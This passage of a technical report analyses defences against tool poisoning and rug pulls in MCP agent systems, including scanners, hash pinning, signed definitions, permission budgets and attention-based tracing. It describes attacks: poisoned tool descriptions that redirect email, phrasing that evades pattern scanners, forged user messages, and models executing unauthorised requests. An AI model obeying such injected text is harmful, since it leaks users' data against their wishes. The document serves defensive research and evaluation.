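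The scanner missed 25 scenarios. In some, the hostile text was outside the description, in places the scanner did not check, such as a tool's result. A developer can fix that by scanning everything that reaches the model. In the others, the text was in the description but did not match the scanner's patterns. That is much harder to fix, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless ways and a list of patterns covers only some of them.

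The 44.4% may also be optimistic, because the scenarios weren't written to evade this scanner. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could keep revising a tool description until it passed.

False alarms have a different cause. Six of the nine flagged descriptions referred to another tool on the same server, usually to advise the model to use that tool instead. This is good documentation, but it has the same form as an attack that steers the model towards a second tool.

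At a false alarm rate of 7.2%, a user with 60 harmless tools would get about four false warnings. False alarms are a bigger problem for a registry, where nearly all descriptions are harmless. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 descriptions, ten of them poisoned, and the rates from the test apply. The scanner would flag four or five of the poisoned descriptions and about 720 harmless ones, so reviewers would read roughly 160 false alarms for each real attack flagged.

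Kraishan's registry census shows that a scan result means little without a measured error rate. Its scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers and found no tool poisoning. That puts the share of servers with poisoning the scanner can recognise below about 0.03%, but the scanner would miss disguised instructions. Kraishan's measured precision of 56% does not cover tool poisoning, because there were no such findings to check by hand.

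For the other classes, precision ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection. Patterns are more accurate when the flaw is visible in the text than when it depends on how a program later uses a value. Kraishan recommends letting the accurate rules block a release automatically and sending findings from the rest for further analysis. Command-like wording in a tool description probably needs that further analysis, since its harm depends on what the model does with it.

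More elaborate scanners try to judge meaning. According to *MCP-DPT*, Cisco's MCP Scanner combines fixed rules with a language model's assessment. MCP-Guard applies patterns first, then a trained classifier, and sends only uncertain cases to a language model. These scanners can recognise unfamiliar phrasing, but their language models also have to process the hostile text, which may influence the verdict.

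MindGuard checks the agent's model for signs that a tool description has distorted the agent's plans, and can trace a bad decision back to the tool responsible. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial model services do not have. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a precision of 94% to 99%, but precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so the figure does not show how many attacks MindGuard misses.

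### How pinning works

Invariant Labs recommended pinning in the post that introduced tool poisoning and rug pulls. It proposed that clients use a hash or checksum to verify a tool's description before running the tool. A host can do this in five steps:

1. Put the definition into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, fixed spacing between them and a single character encoding.
2. Compute a hash of the result. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
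3. When the user approves the server, store the hash with the server's identity, the tool's name and the full definition.
4. Each time the server lists its tools, repeat the first two steps and compare the new hash with the stored one.
5. If they match, load the definition. If they differ, or if the tool has no stored hash, keep the definition out of the model's context, show the user what is new and ask for approval again.

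For an approved definition D0 and a newly listed definition D, this amounts to

```
h0 = SHA-256(standard_form(D0))     stored at approval
h  = SHA-256(standard_form(D))      computed at each listing

h = h0:  load D
h ≠ h0:  withhold D and ask the user
```

The standard form matters because a server can send the same data with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces between them, and each version would produce a different hash. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* reports a mistake of this kind. A program had removed the spaces around each description before hashing it, but a later check did not, so the check wrongly reported 34 of 781 stored results as out of date.

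Normalizing a definition too heavily before hashing it causes the opposite error, a missed change. If the standard form drops unusual characters from a description, an attacker could change those characters without changing the hash, and the model would still receive them. A host can avoid this by giving the model exactly the text it hashed.

The host also has to keep the stored values between sessions. Common frameworks fetch the tool list at most once per session, so a hash held only in memory would be lost before there was a new list to compare it with. The full definition is worth storing too, because a hash shows only that something changed, and the user needs to know what changed.

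### Three changes to a weather tool

Suppose a user has approved the weather server with definition D0, and the operator then makes one of three changes:

| What the operator changes | New hash | What the host does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to put private data into forecast requests | Different | Withholds the definition and asks | Attack stopped if the user refuses |
| Corrects a spelling mistake in the description | Different | Withholds the definition and asks | False alarm |
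| Rewrites the server's code to sell users' locations and leaves the definition alone | Same | Loads the definition | Attack missed |

In the first case, pinning works without interpreting the new sentence, so clever wording does not help the attacker. Pinning still depends on the user to read the change and recognise it as hostile.

The spelling correction produces the same prompt because a hash does not show how large or important a change is. Letting the host accept small changes automatically would be risky, because changing one word can reverse an instruction, and a new default value in a schema can make a private repository public.

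It is unclear how often users would have to answer such prompts. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that developers change tools often, but registry data suggests that the changes are unevenly spread across servers. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, 3.3% of server descriptions changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes to registry entries. If tool definitions follow the same pattern, most servers would rarely trigger a prompt and a few would trigger them often. But the study tracked the short summary of each server in the registry, not the tool definitions that a host would pin.

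At least half of the servers in Kraishan's census that changed their registry entry did so on the day of their first release, so a user who installs a new server may be prompted to approve a change almost immediately. A company can spare its employees these prompts by having one reviewer approve each change for everyone.

Detecting the third change requires package pinning for a local server, or tests of the tool's behaviour for a remote one. These tests catch only some changes. When Chen and colleagues applied ProbeID to the seven tools whose answers had drifted during their study, it rejected three and accepted four. Three of the accepted tools had only one recorded test each, so more tests per tool might improve the result.

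### When the first version is bad

Pinning cannot help if D0 was already poisoned when the user approved it. As long as the definition stays unchanged, it matches the stored hash and the host raises no warning. If the operator removes the hostile instruction, the hash will no longer match, and the host will warn about the clean version.

This limit is serious because OX Security found that 82% of the servers it flagged were malicious from the first version it observed. A host therefore needs another check at approval, such as a scan or a human review. It can then attach the result to the hash and repeat the check only after a mismatch.

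The same method works for a registry that scans what it lists. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* counted about 39 changed descriptions a day in a registry of roughly 19,000 servers, which is a small load for an automated scanner. Rechecking just the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the already-listed servers whose descriptions changed, mainly because few servers had any earlier changes to rank them by.

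### Signed definitions: ETDI

Bhatt and colleagues' ETDI, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, combines pinning with digital signatures. Its basic version works as follows:

1. The supplier creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to clients, for example through the host's software or a trusted key registry.
2. The supplier uses the private key to sign the whole definition, including a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs.
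3. The client checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or refuse to run it.
4. The client looks for an earlier approval. It asks the user about a new tool, a new version, or an old version number with different content. Each host's own policy decides what to do with a version older than the approved one.
5. After approval, the client stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

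The last two steps are pinning. The signature distinguishes the supplier's changes from anyone else's. If an intruder alters a definition without the private key, the check in step 3 fails and the user has nothing to decide. ETDI's sample code reports "tampering" when the content changes under the same version number, but only after the signature has passed. Someone with the key must have made the change, so a careless supplier, a dishonest one or a stolen key is a better explanation than alteration in transit.

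In an extended version that uses OAuth, an identity provider that the client trusts issues a token for each tool. The token specifies the tool, its version and its permitted scopes. The client checks who issued the token and whether it matches the tool's definition. The provider can also revoke a token, so defenders can respond quickly when an attacker takes over a supplier.

ETDI can also check each call against a policy. Before a tool runs, the host sends a policy engine the tool's identity, the intended action, the target (such as a file or an email address), and details such as the user and the time. The engine then permits or denies the call. A company could use such a policy to let a document tool read public reports but not personnel files.

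A related feature records the order in which tools run and blocks forbidden sequences. This would not have stopped the redirected email, because the model never called the malicious tool. A policy listing permitted recipients could have stopped it.

### What ETDI assumes and what remains untested

ETDI assumes an honest user and host, private keys that stay secret, and public keys that reach clients safely. With the policy checks, it also assumes that the policies are correct and that every access to a protected resource goes through the policy engine. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to certify or audit servers and clients to guarantee this.

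In the ETDI paper's own example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's Documents folder. Only the tool's code changes, so the signature remains valid and the hash still matches. ETDI lets a supplier include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests and responses of the service behind it, but searching a folder need not alter that contract. A policy check could block the search only if the server's code had to go through the policy engine to open files, and an ordinary program on the user's machine doesn't have to.

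Bhatt and colleagues built a modified version of MCP's Python SDK to show that the design is feasible. They report no measurements of how many attacks it stops, how much delay it adds or how users respond to its prompts. The open problems they list are delay, key management, the difficulty of explaining policies to users, and the need for many suppliers and clients to adopt the scheme.

A signature is most useful when the host knows whose signature to expect. It is no evidence that an unknown developer is honest. Applied to four earlier cases, the three controls would probably have done the following:

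| Case | Scanning the definition | Pinning | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' addition tool | Likely to detect the blunt instructions | No help, because the first version was hostile | No help, because the supplier could sign it |
| Deadbugz | Could help only if the host scanned again after the change | Detects the change | No help, because the operator could sign both versions |
| postmark-mcp | Nothing hostile in the text | Keeps out version 1.0.16 if the host pins the package | Exposes the impostor if the host expects Postmark's key |
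| MIOU's fake exchange tools | Nothing hostile in the text | No help, because the first version was hostile | Exposes the impostor if the host expects the exchange's key |

### Five rejected reports

Agent frameworks could run some of these checks, but none of the eleven that Shaikh and Montaruli studied does. The recipients of the researchers' five reports rejected them for the following reasons:

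| Recipient | Subject | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP software kit (SDK) | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls, and the attacker controls any notice of a change |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplies |
| LangChain | Skipped validation of tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changed schemas | The attacker must already control the server, which the documentation describes as trusted |
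| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Connecting a server is a trusted configuration choice, and users should vet servers like any other outside service |

The SDK's maintainers wrote that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". deepset came closest to the researchers' position and promised to explain the risks more clearly in its documentation.

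Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that those responsible for each layer point to another layer and nobody takes responsibility, so users depend on the model alone. They add that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, and that any update could change that resistance.

The replies are less circular than this suggests. The SDK's maintainers assign the job to the host, and Microsoft and deepset assign it to whoever decides to connect a server. In many companies, the team that builds the application fills both roles. The researchers interpret LangChain's reply as passing responsibility to model providers, but the sentences they quote do not mention model providers. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether application developers can reasonably do this work without help from the libraries they use.

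### The case for each side

The vendors' best argument is that a library lacks the information to judge a description. LangChain runs inside many different applications. It has no record of which servers a company trusts or what its users have approved, and no interface of its own for asking them. An instruction to use a second tool could be an attack or exactly what the developer wants. The researchers' own test results support this view, because a library using their scanner would have disrupted 7.2% of the harmless tools and still let through more than half of the attacks. Developers might also take fewer precautions if they believed the library was protecting them.

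This argument is much weaker against pinning. Comparing two hashes requires no judgement about what a description means, and the library already handles every definition on its way to the model. It could report a mismatch and let the application decide what to do. Otherwise, each team has to write this check itself, and many will not. LangChain had 126 million monthly Python downloads as of May 2026, so an optional feature there could reach many applications.

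Pydantic AI, another framework, rejects a second tool with the same name without judging the meaning of its definition. This blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios before the model received anything.

Pinning does not rely on change notices, which the SDK maintainers rightly say an attacker can withhold or fake. The host compares whatever definition it receives with the pinned one. Reviewing calls is a poor substitute for pinning because the harmful call may look like a normal use of a trusted tool.

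Microsoft and deepset's argument is stronger for reviewed local servers than for remote ones, where the comparison with other outside services fails. A conventional program uses an outside service in ways its developer wrote in advance, but a new tool description can change how an agent uses every other tool.

The most workable arrangement would be for the library to compute and compare the hashes, and for the host to ask the user for approvals and store them. Scanning fits better in registries and company review processes, where someone can investigate the false alarms.

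Shaikh and Montaruli also want the protocol to label text as either description or instruction, so that clients can treat the two differently. This would help little by itself, because the server would write the label, as it does with annotations, and a hostile server could label its instructions as description.

### Guidance from public bodies and industry

*MCP-DPT* assigns each attack to the earliest part of the system that could prevent it, with a second part as a fallback. It divides MCP into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registry and supply chain. For a rug pull, the registry and approval stage comes first, and the host is the fallback because the malicious behaviour may appear only while the tool is running.

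That order makes sense in principle, but the official registry does not store tool definitions, so it cannot yet detect when one changes. Kraishan recommends that the registry store a version of each definition, publish the differences in a form clients can process, and require new consent when a server's address moves to a different host.

*MCP-DPT* also compares 13 defences with 49 attacks. No defence covers more than 38% of the attacks assigned to the host, and 11 of the 13 count as covering tool poisoning. A defence counts as covering an attack if it is in a position to detect or limit it under common assumptions, whether or not anyone has measured how well it does so. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would also cover tool poisoning by that standard, although it missed more than half of their scenarios. The list of 49 attacks has no separate entry for rug pulls, even though the paper's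 main example is one.

The NSA's May 2026 guidance for organisations that deploy MCP recommends choosing maintained servers, reviewing their code strictly, running them locally where possible, and keeping an inventory that records each server's version and patch history. It also recommends filtering tool output before passing it on, but warns that security proxies built for MCP are still immature.

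The agency uses "scanning" and "signing" differently from how they are used above. By "scanning" it mostly means searching a company's network for unauthorised or unprotected MCP servers, which a scan of tool descriptions does not do. By "signing" it means signing individual messages, with expiry times to prevent reuse. A signature would show that nobody had altered a tool list on its way to the client, but a hostile server can sign a hostile list. The agency concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

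The beta version of the *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security guides, has tool poisoning as its third entry. The entry covers compromised tools and their outputs, so it is broader than hostile text in a definition. Rug pulls have no entry of their own and could fall under either tool poisoning or the fourth entry, which covers supply-chain attacks and altered dependencies. Because of this overlap, the list is more useful as a checklist than as a way to assign responsibility for the checks.

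Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to the tool-poisoning entry, recommends allowing only approved tools in production and reviewing any change to a tool's description or behaviour. This is compatible with Microsoft's reply about AutoGen, because both leave the work to the organisation that deploys the agent. But if a framework never compares tool definitions, developers have to build that comparison before they can find changes to review.

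## Limiting what servers can do to one another

Scanning, pinning and signing are meant to keep hostile text away from the model, but some of that text will still get through. Other defences restrict what tool calls can do even if the model follows it, just as Tymshare's operating system could have protected the billing file whatever name the user typed.

These limits would matter less if developers could train models to resist every injection.

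### Why training may not be enough

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that agents acting on their own will always face a trade-off. They start from the premise that an injection need not contain an instruction. For example, an email may ask for a travel refund and add that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay only if the department head did approve it, and the agent can't determine that from the email's wording.

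Their proof compares two situations. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced exactly the same evidence and the action is inappropriate. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both:

```
chance of carrying out the attack     = p
chance of blocking the proper action  = 1 − p
sum of the two errors                 = 1
```

An agent that acts on such evidence 90% of the time carries out 90% of the attacks and blocks 10% of the proper requests. Training can change how often it acts, but can't reduce both errors at once.

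Invariant Labs' example of redirected email fits this pattern. The attacker wrote in the poisoned description that a technical problem required every message to go to one address. A real mail system could have such a rule, and a model that has only the text cannot check whether this one does.

The proof holds only if the two situations are indistinguishable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they do not prove such situations exist in every deployment, and that extra verification can remove the ambiguity. A host that records where each definition came from can distinguish a notice sent by the mail provider from a claim made by a calculator, and it can also ask the user. The proof does not estimate how often agents meet such cases, and it assumes that someone has already decided which actions are appropriate. Shaikh and Montaruli cite it as an impossibility result for agents under indirect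 prompt injection, a broader claim than it establishes. The proof is a good argument for adding checks outside the model.

The paper tested attacks on an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no authorisation from its user to send anything. A second model wrote hostile emails and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails written in advance. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, did little better than chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from nearly identical harmless ones.

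The set-up favoured the attacker, who had the assistant's system prompt. That prompt also told the assistant not to ask the user before sending an email it considered appropriate, which ruled out the most obvious check. The hostile text arrived by email, so the 96.7% figure does not measure tool poisoning. It does give reason to doubt that a low attack success rate measured with fixed texts would stay low against a persistent attacker.

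### Separate contexts

Giving each server its own agent and context is the most direct way to stop servers from influencing each other. An agent that handles mail receives only the mail server's definitions, so a calculator's description cannot affect it. With ten servers, this removes all 90 routes by which one server could influence another.

Separation makes many useful tasks harder, because they involve several servers. To publish a summary of an email thread, for example, someone has to move text from the mail agent to the web agent. The assistant loses much of its value if the user does this by hand, but a coordinating agent can pass along hostile text with the summary. Separation also wouldn't have helped in the GitHub case, where one server supplied everything the attacker needed. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, an agent cut off from outside content will also ignore genuine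 approvals along with forged ones.

Researchers have tried to let servers keep working together while protecting only the agent's planning. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model, which cannot call tools, processes outside text. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that CaMeL and two similar designs, IsolateGPT and PFI, fail against tool poisoning because the planner must read tool definitions to write a plan.

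Their example uses a CaMeL policy that allows email only to recipients the user has named. If a poisoned description is in the planner's context, the planner may write the attacker's address into the plan. CaMeL treats anything the planner writes as coming from the user, so the call passes the check. This is a case study, and their comparative tests did not include CaMeL or IsolateGPT. A company could reduce this risk by giving the planner only tool definitions that its staff have reviewed and pinned, but they would have to do this for every tool.

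### Fewer permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, each server and agent gets only the access its task requires. A read-only mode is a simple way to apply this. GitHub offers one for its MCP server, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol post on annotations. Read-only mode would have prevented the leak in the GitHub case, because the agent published what it found by opening a pull request.

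Least privilege takes effort because someone has to decide which permissions each task needs and update them when the task changes. It also can't remove a permission the task depends on. For example, an assistant that answers email must be able to send it.

Users can also state limits in words. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with emails in which a colleague made two requests, only one of which the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user added that any external message needed their approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never carried out the unauthorised request, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. However, these emails contained no attack, and nothing else stops a model that ignores a written limit.

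### Two accidental protections

Two of the agent frameworks in the November 2026 study had unusually low attack success rates, although neither has a deliberate defence against tool poisoning.

Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded in 16.6% of runs. That figure includes 250 runs counted as resisted because they ended early. In those runs, the hostile server had reused a legitimate tool's name, which the framework doesn't allow. Of the 492 attacks in the other runs, 123 (25.0%) succeeded, about the same rate as for frameworks without this rule, so the name check accounts for essentially all of Pydantic AI's advantage.

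An attacker can get around the check by choosing a new name. The rule can cause problems for honest servers, because two of them may both offer a tool called `search`. A hostile server could also reuse a name to stop the agent from starting.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to other frameworks. For five of them, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the hostile definition when names clashed, because the frameworks' own code would have failed or dropped one of the tools. Without this change, some of the five might have blocked a few of the same attacks.

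AG2 had the lowest rate, at 4.6% (37 of 810 runs). In 24 of the 37, the agent read the planted file. In the other 13, it put the test server's address into a call, but no request arrived. The cause was AG2's executor, which turns the model's output into tool calls and rarely completed the outgoing request with any of the 18 models.

Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework. AG2 does not inspect tool descriptions, and the model still produces the harmful call, which would run if a developer connected the tools to the executor differently. The same behaviour may also block legitimate requests, but the study did not measure how often agents completed ordinary tasks. A deliberate version of this protection would need a rule for which calls to refuse.

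### Tainted sessions, network limits and confirmation

A host can treat a session as tainted once untrusted text enters it. The host then blocks any action that could send data out, or asks the user first. This does not depend on recognising the text as hostile, but the host must know which tools bring in outside text and which can send data out.

In practice, nearly every session becomes tainted. If the host treats the tool definitions of unreviewed servers as untrusted, the session is tainted before the user types anything, but if it doesn't, it misses tool poisoning. A mail assistant is tainted as soon as it opens a message from a stranger. Users would then face prompts for almost every outgoing action, and many would stop reading them.

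Network limits do not depend on the model or on the user's attention. A firewall can allow a local server to contact only a short list of addresses, or none. The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever a company needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out. Network limits suit a calculator better than a web browser, which has to reach addresses nobody listed in advance. They also don't stop data from leaving through an approved service, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the stolen chats were sent through the user's own account.

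Asking the user to confirm a tool call is useful only if the prompt shows every argument in full, without the sideways scrolling that hid the stolen chats. A user could then have spotted the wrong address in the redirected email. Agno, another framework in the study, lets developers require confirmation before a tool runs. Shaikh and Montaruli object that this covers the action but not the tool description that led to it. A host could also highlight values that the user never supplied, such as an unfamiliar recipient. Highlighting would help less with a long report, because the model writes most of the text.

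### ChainCaps: permissions that can only shrink

All these controls can approve each step of a task and still permit a harmful result. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering. In its example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public pay data from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The company allows each of the four tools but does not want salary data in outgoing mail.

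ChainCaps is a proxy that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It attaches a budget to each piece of data, which is the set of places the data may still go. The operator sets the starting budgets in manifests, files that describe each data source and tool. When a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy calculates

```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ ... ∩ B(xk)
```

Here, B is a budget and Pass(t) is the operator's upper limit for anything the tool produces. Before a call that sends, writes or runs something, the proxy checks that every piece of data behind the arguments still has that destination in its budget. For the salary example, the budgets might be:

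| Step | Budget or requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary spreadsheet | {display} | Data enters with this budget |
| Fetch the public pay data | {display, email} | Data enters with this budget |
| Summarise both, with Pass = {display, email} | {display} | The summary keeps only what both sources allow |
| Show the summary to the user | Needs display | Allowed |
| Email the summary | Needs email | Blocked |

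An intersection never adds a destination, so the agent cannot restore the permission by rewriting or translating the summary. Jiang and colleagues prove that the proxy lets data reach a destination only if all of the data's sources permitted it at the start or the operator issues a signed, single-use exception. The proof assumes accurate manifests and covers only data that passes through the proxy.

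Budgets are also more precise than labels such as "secret". Ten kinds of destination can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A system with one label per piece of data would need 1,024 labels to distinguish these combinations, while a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries.

The proxy can't determine which words in the context led the model to write an argument, so it also keeps a budget for the whole context. Once the salaries are in the context, their limits apply to everything the model writes, and the proxy may block an unrelated email about lunch. On harmless tasks designed to be difficult, false alarms reached 45%. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%, but a reset is safe only if the salaries are no longer in the model's context.

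Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, running each task three times with the proxy and three times without:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
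| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

In most of the attacks that still succeeded, data moved where the proxy could not observe it, for instance when the agent wrote a script and ran it later. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call, so speed is not an obstacle to using it.

How well ChainCaps works depends on how well the manifests are written. In a separate test, it blocked 100% of attacks with manifests written by experts, 90.9% with manifests written from a checklist, and only 27.3% with naive manifests. With the naive manifests, the agent also completed only half of its ordinary tasks. A company with dozens of servers would have to describe every tool well and update the descriptions as the tools change.

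The researchers also replayed recorded runs to compare ChainCaps with simplified versions of two earlier ideas. On the Claude Sonnet 4 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of attacks, secrecy labels 16.7% and isolation of individual tool calls 8.3%. ChainCaps blocked a smaller share than in the live tests, probably because the recordings include runs in which the model never tried the harmful step. That would explain why, across the five models, the share blocked roughly follows the attack success rate without a defence.

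The attack tasks included indirect injection, but Jiang and colleagues do not list poisoned tool definitions among them. The budget rule should still apply, because it does not depend on why the model proposed a call. If the budget for a user's mail excludes the public website, text from an arithmetic server cannot cause the mail to be published there.

Other cases depend on details in the manifests. A remote calculator receives whatever the agent puts in its arguments, so its manifest has to treat a call as sending data out. For tools without a manifest, the proxy looks for keywords in names and descriptions, which a hostile server writes for its own tools. The redirected email held only what the user had just asked to send, so a budget would have stopped it only if the budget also limited recipients. Jiang and colleagues exclude compromised servers that hide what they do.

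Other researchers apply the same shrinking rule to agents and skills. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), a skill that hands work to another skill can pass on only permissions it already has. *AgentCap* (2026) enforces this between agents with signed tokens. It checks every link in the delegation chain at each use and treats a request for wider permissions as invalid. These rules would help a company that runs a separate agent for each server. They would not have stopped the redirected email, because a single agent with full permissions did everything without delegating.

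### MindGuard: tracing a call to its source

After a shadowing attack, the host's log shows a call to a trusted tool but not the text that caused it. MindGuard, by several of the researchers behind *MCPTox*, tries to trace the call back to that text using the model's attention, the weights it gives to earlier tokens as it produces each new one. Wang and colleagues found that when a model follows a poisoned description, the call depends heavily on a tool the model did not call and only weakly on the user's request.

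MindGuard works as follows:

1. It locates the user's request, each tool definition and the proposed call in the model's input and output.
2. It discards tokens that attract attention whatever they mean, which many models have.
3. It adds up the squares of the remaining weights to estimate how strongly each definition, and the request, influenced the call.
4. For each tool that the model did not call, it computes a ratio:

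```
              influence of the uncalled tool
ratio = ------------------------------------------------
        influence of the request + influence of the called tool
```

5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, it flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the source.

Suppose that in the redirected email, the addition tool had an influence of 0.6, the user's request 0.2 and the email tool 0.3. The ratio would be 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, above a threshold of 0.9.

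The tests used data from *MCPTox* and five small open-weight models, two of which ran both with and without reasoning. MindGuard classified 95.3% of calls correctly on average, and when it detected an attack, it identified the right tool 98.6% of the time. It added less than a second per call.

The 94% to 99% that later papers quote for MindGuard is an average over all thresholds, measured with harmless calls from contexts with no poisoned tool. When the harmless calls also came from poisoned contexts, the average fell to 93.2%, and to 81.6% for Mistral-7b. For Qwen3-8b at a strict threshold, MindGuard caught 91.2% of attacks (62 of only 68) with a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

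MindGuard needs the model's attention weights, so only the model's provider or a company running its own copy of an open-weight model can use it. Customers of an online service would depend on the provider to offer the check.

Its scope is also narrower than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues leave out calls to the poisoned tool itself because, they argue, ordinary permission systems can detect them. This excludes the original addition-tool attack, which sent the private key as an argument to the poisoned tool. The ratio covers tool definitions but not tool results. It might also flag the many harmless descriptions that recommend another tool.

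Wang and colleagues call their method a heuristic because attention does not prove that a piece of text caused a decision. They argue that an attacker would struggle to steer the model with text that draws little of its attention, but they report no test against an attacker who tries. *ChainWatch* (2026), a proposal for detecting attacks from sequences of calls, notes that the published tests of MindGuard and two other defences, MCP-Guard and MCPShield, include no multi-step attacks. MindGuard might therefore miss an attack that reads mail in one call and publishes it in a later one, and nobody has measured how often.

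### The debate over tool annotations

Several of these controls require the host to have information about what each tool does. MCP tools can provide it in annotations such as `readOnlyHint`, but a hostile server can falsify them.

MCP's developers disagreed from the start about how clients should treat tool annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with untrusted ones. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

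The case for richer annotations is that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe for an agent that can't send anything out, but dangerous for one that also reads strangers' web pages and can publish posts. A host can detect this combination, called the lethal trifecta, only if it can identify which tool contributes which part. The current `openWorldHint` covers both reading outside content and sending data out, although the two carry different risks. An earlier version of the post on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) describes a possible `egressHint` that would cover only sending.

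The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a host that assumes the worst about any server it has no reason to trust does not need accurate labels from a hostile one. In the three-server example, the host needs accurate labels from the mail server, which reads private data, and from the web server, which can publish. It treats the unknown arithmetic server as a source of untrusted text regardless of its labels. It can then ask the user before any mail goes to the website.

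MCP's defaults are already cautious, since a client should assume that a tool without annotations is destructive and reaches the outside world. But more than half of the tools in one registry sample had no annotations, so a host that applied these defaults strictly would constantly interrupt its users. When the post appeared in March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents tend to prefer sandboxes to prompts, while companies want more annotations.

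The most ambitious proposal is SEP-1913, from developers at GitHub and OpenAI. It would label both tools and the results of calling them, and a session's sensitivity could only rise. This resembles the shrinking budgets of ChainCaps, but under SEP-1913 the servers supply the labels and each host decides whether to act on them.

None of these proposals is close to certain adoption. In March 2026, five were open, two as drafts and three at an earlier stage. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, sets up a group to review them and lists four proposals under discussion, all drafts, including SEP-1913 and a way for a client to ask what a tool would do with specific arguments before calling it. The group can only make recommendations. In late November, the Model Context Protocol site still listed as an open question whether results should have annotations at all.

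The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog, and any proposal that isn't ready will move to a later version. Until then, hosts that track sensitive data across servers have to rely on labels written by their own developers or operators.
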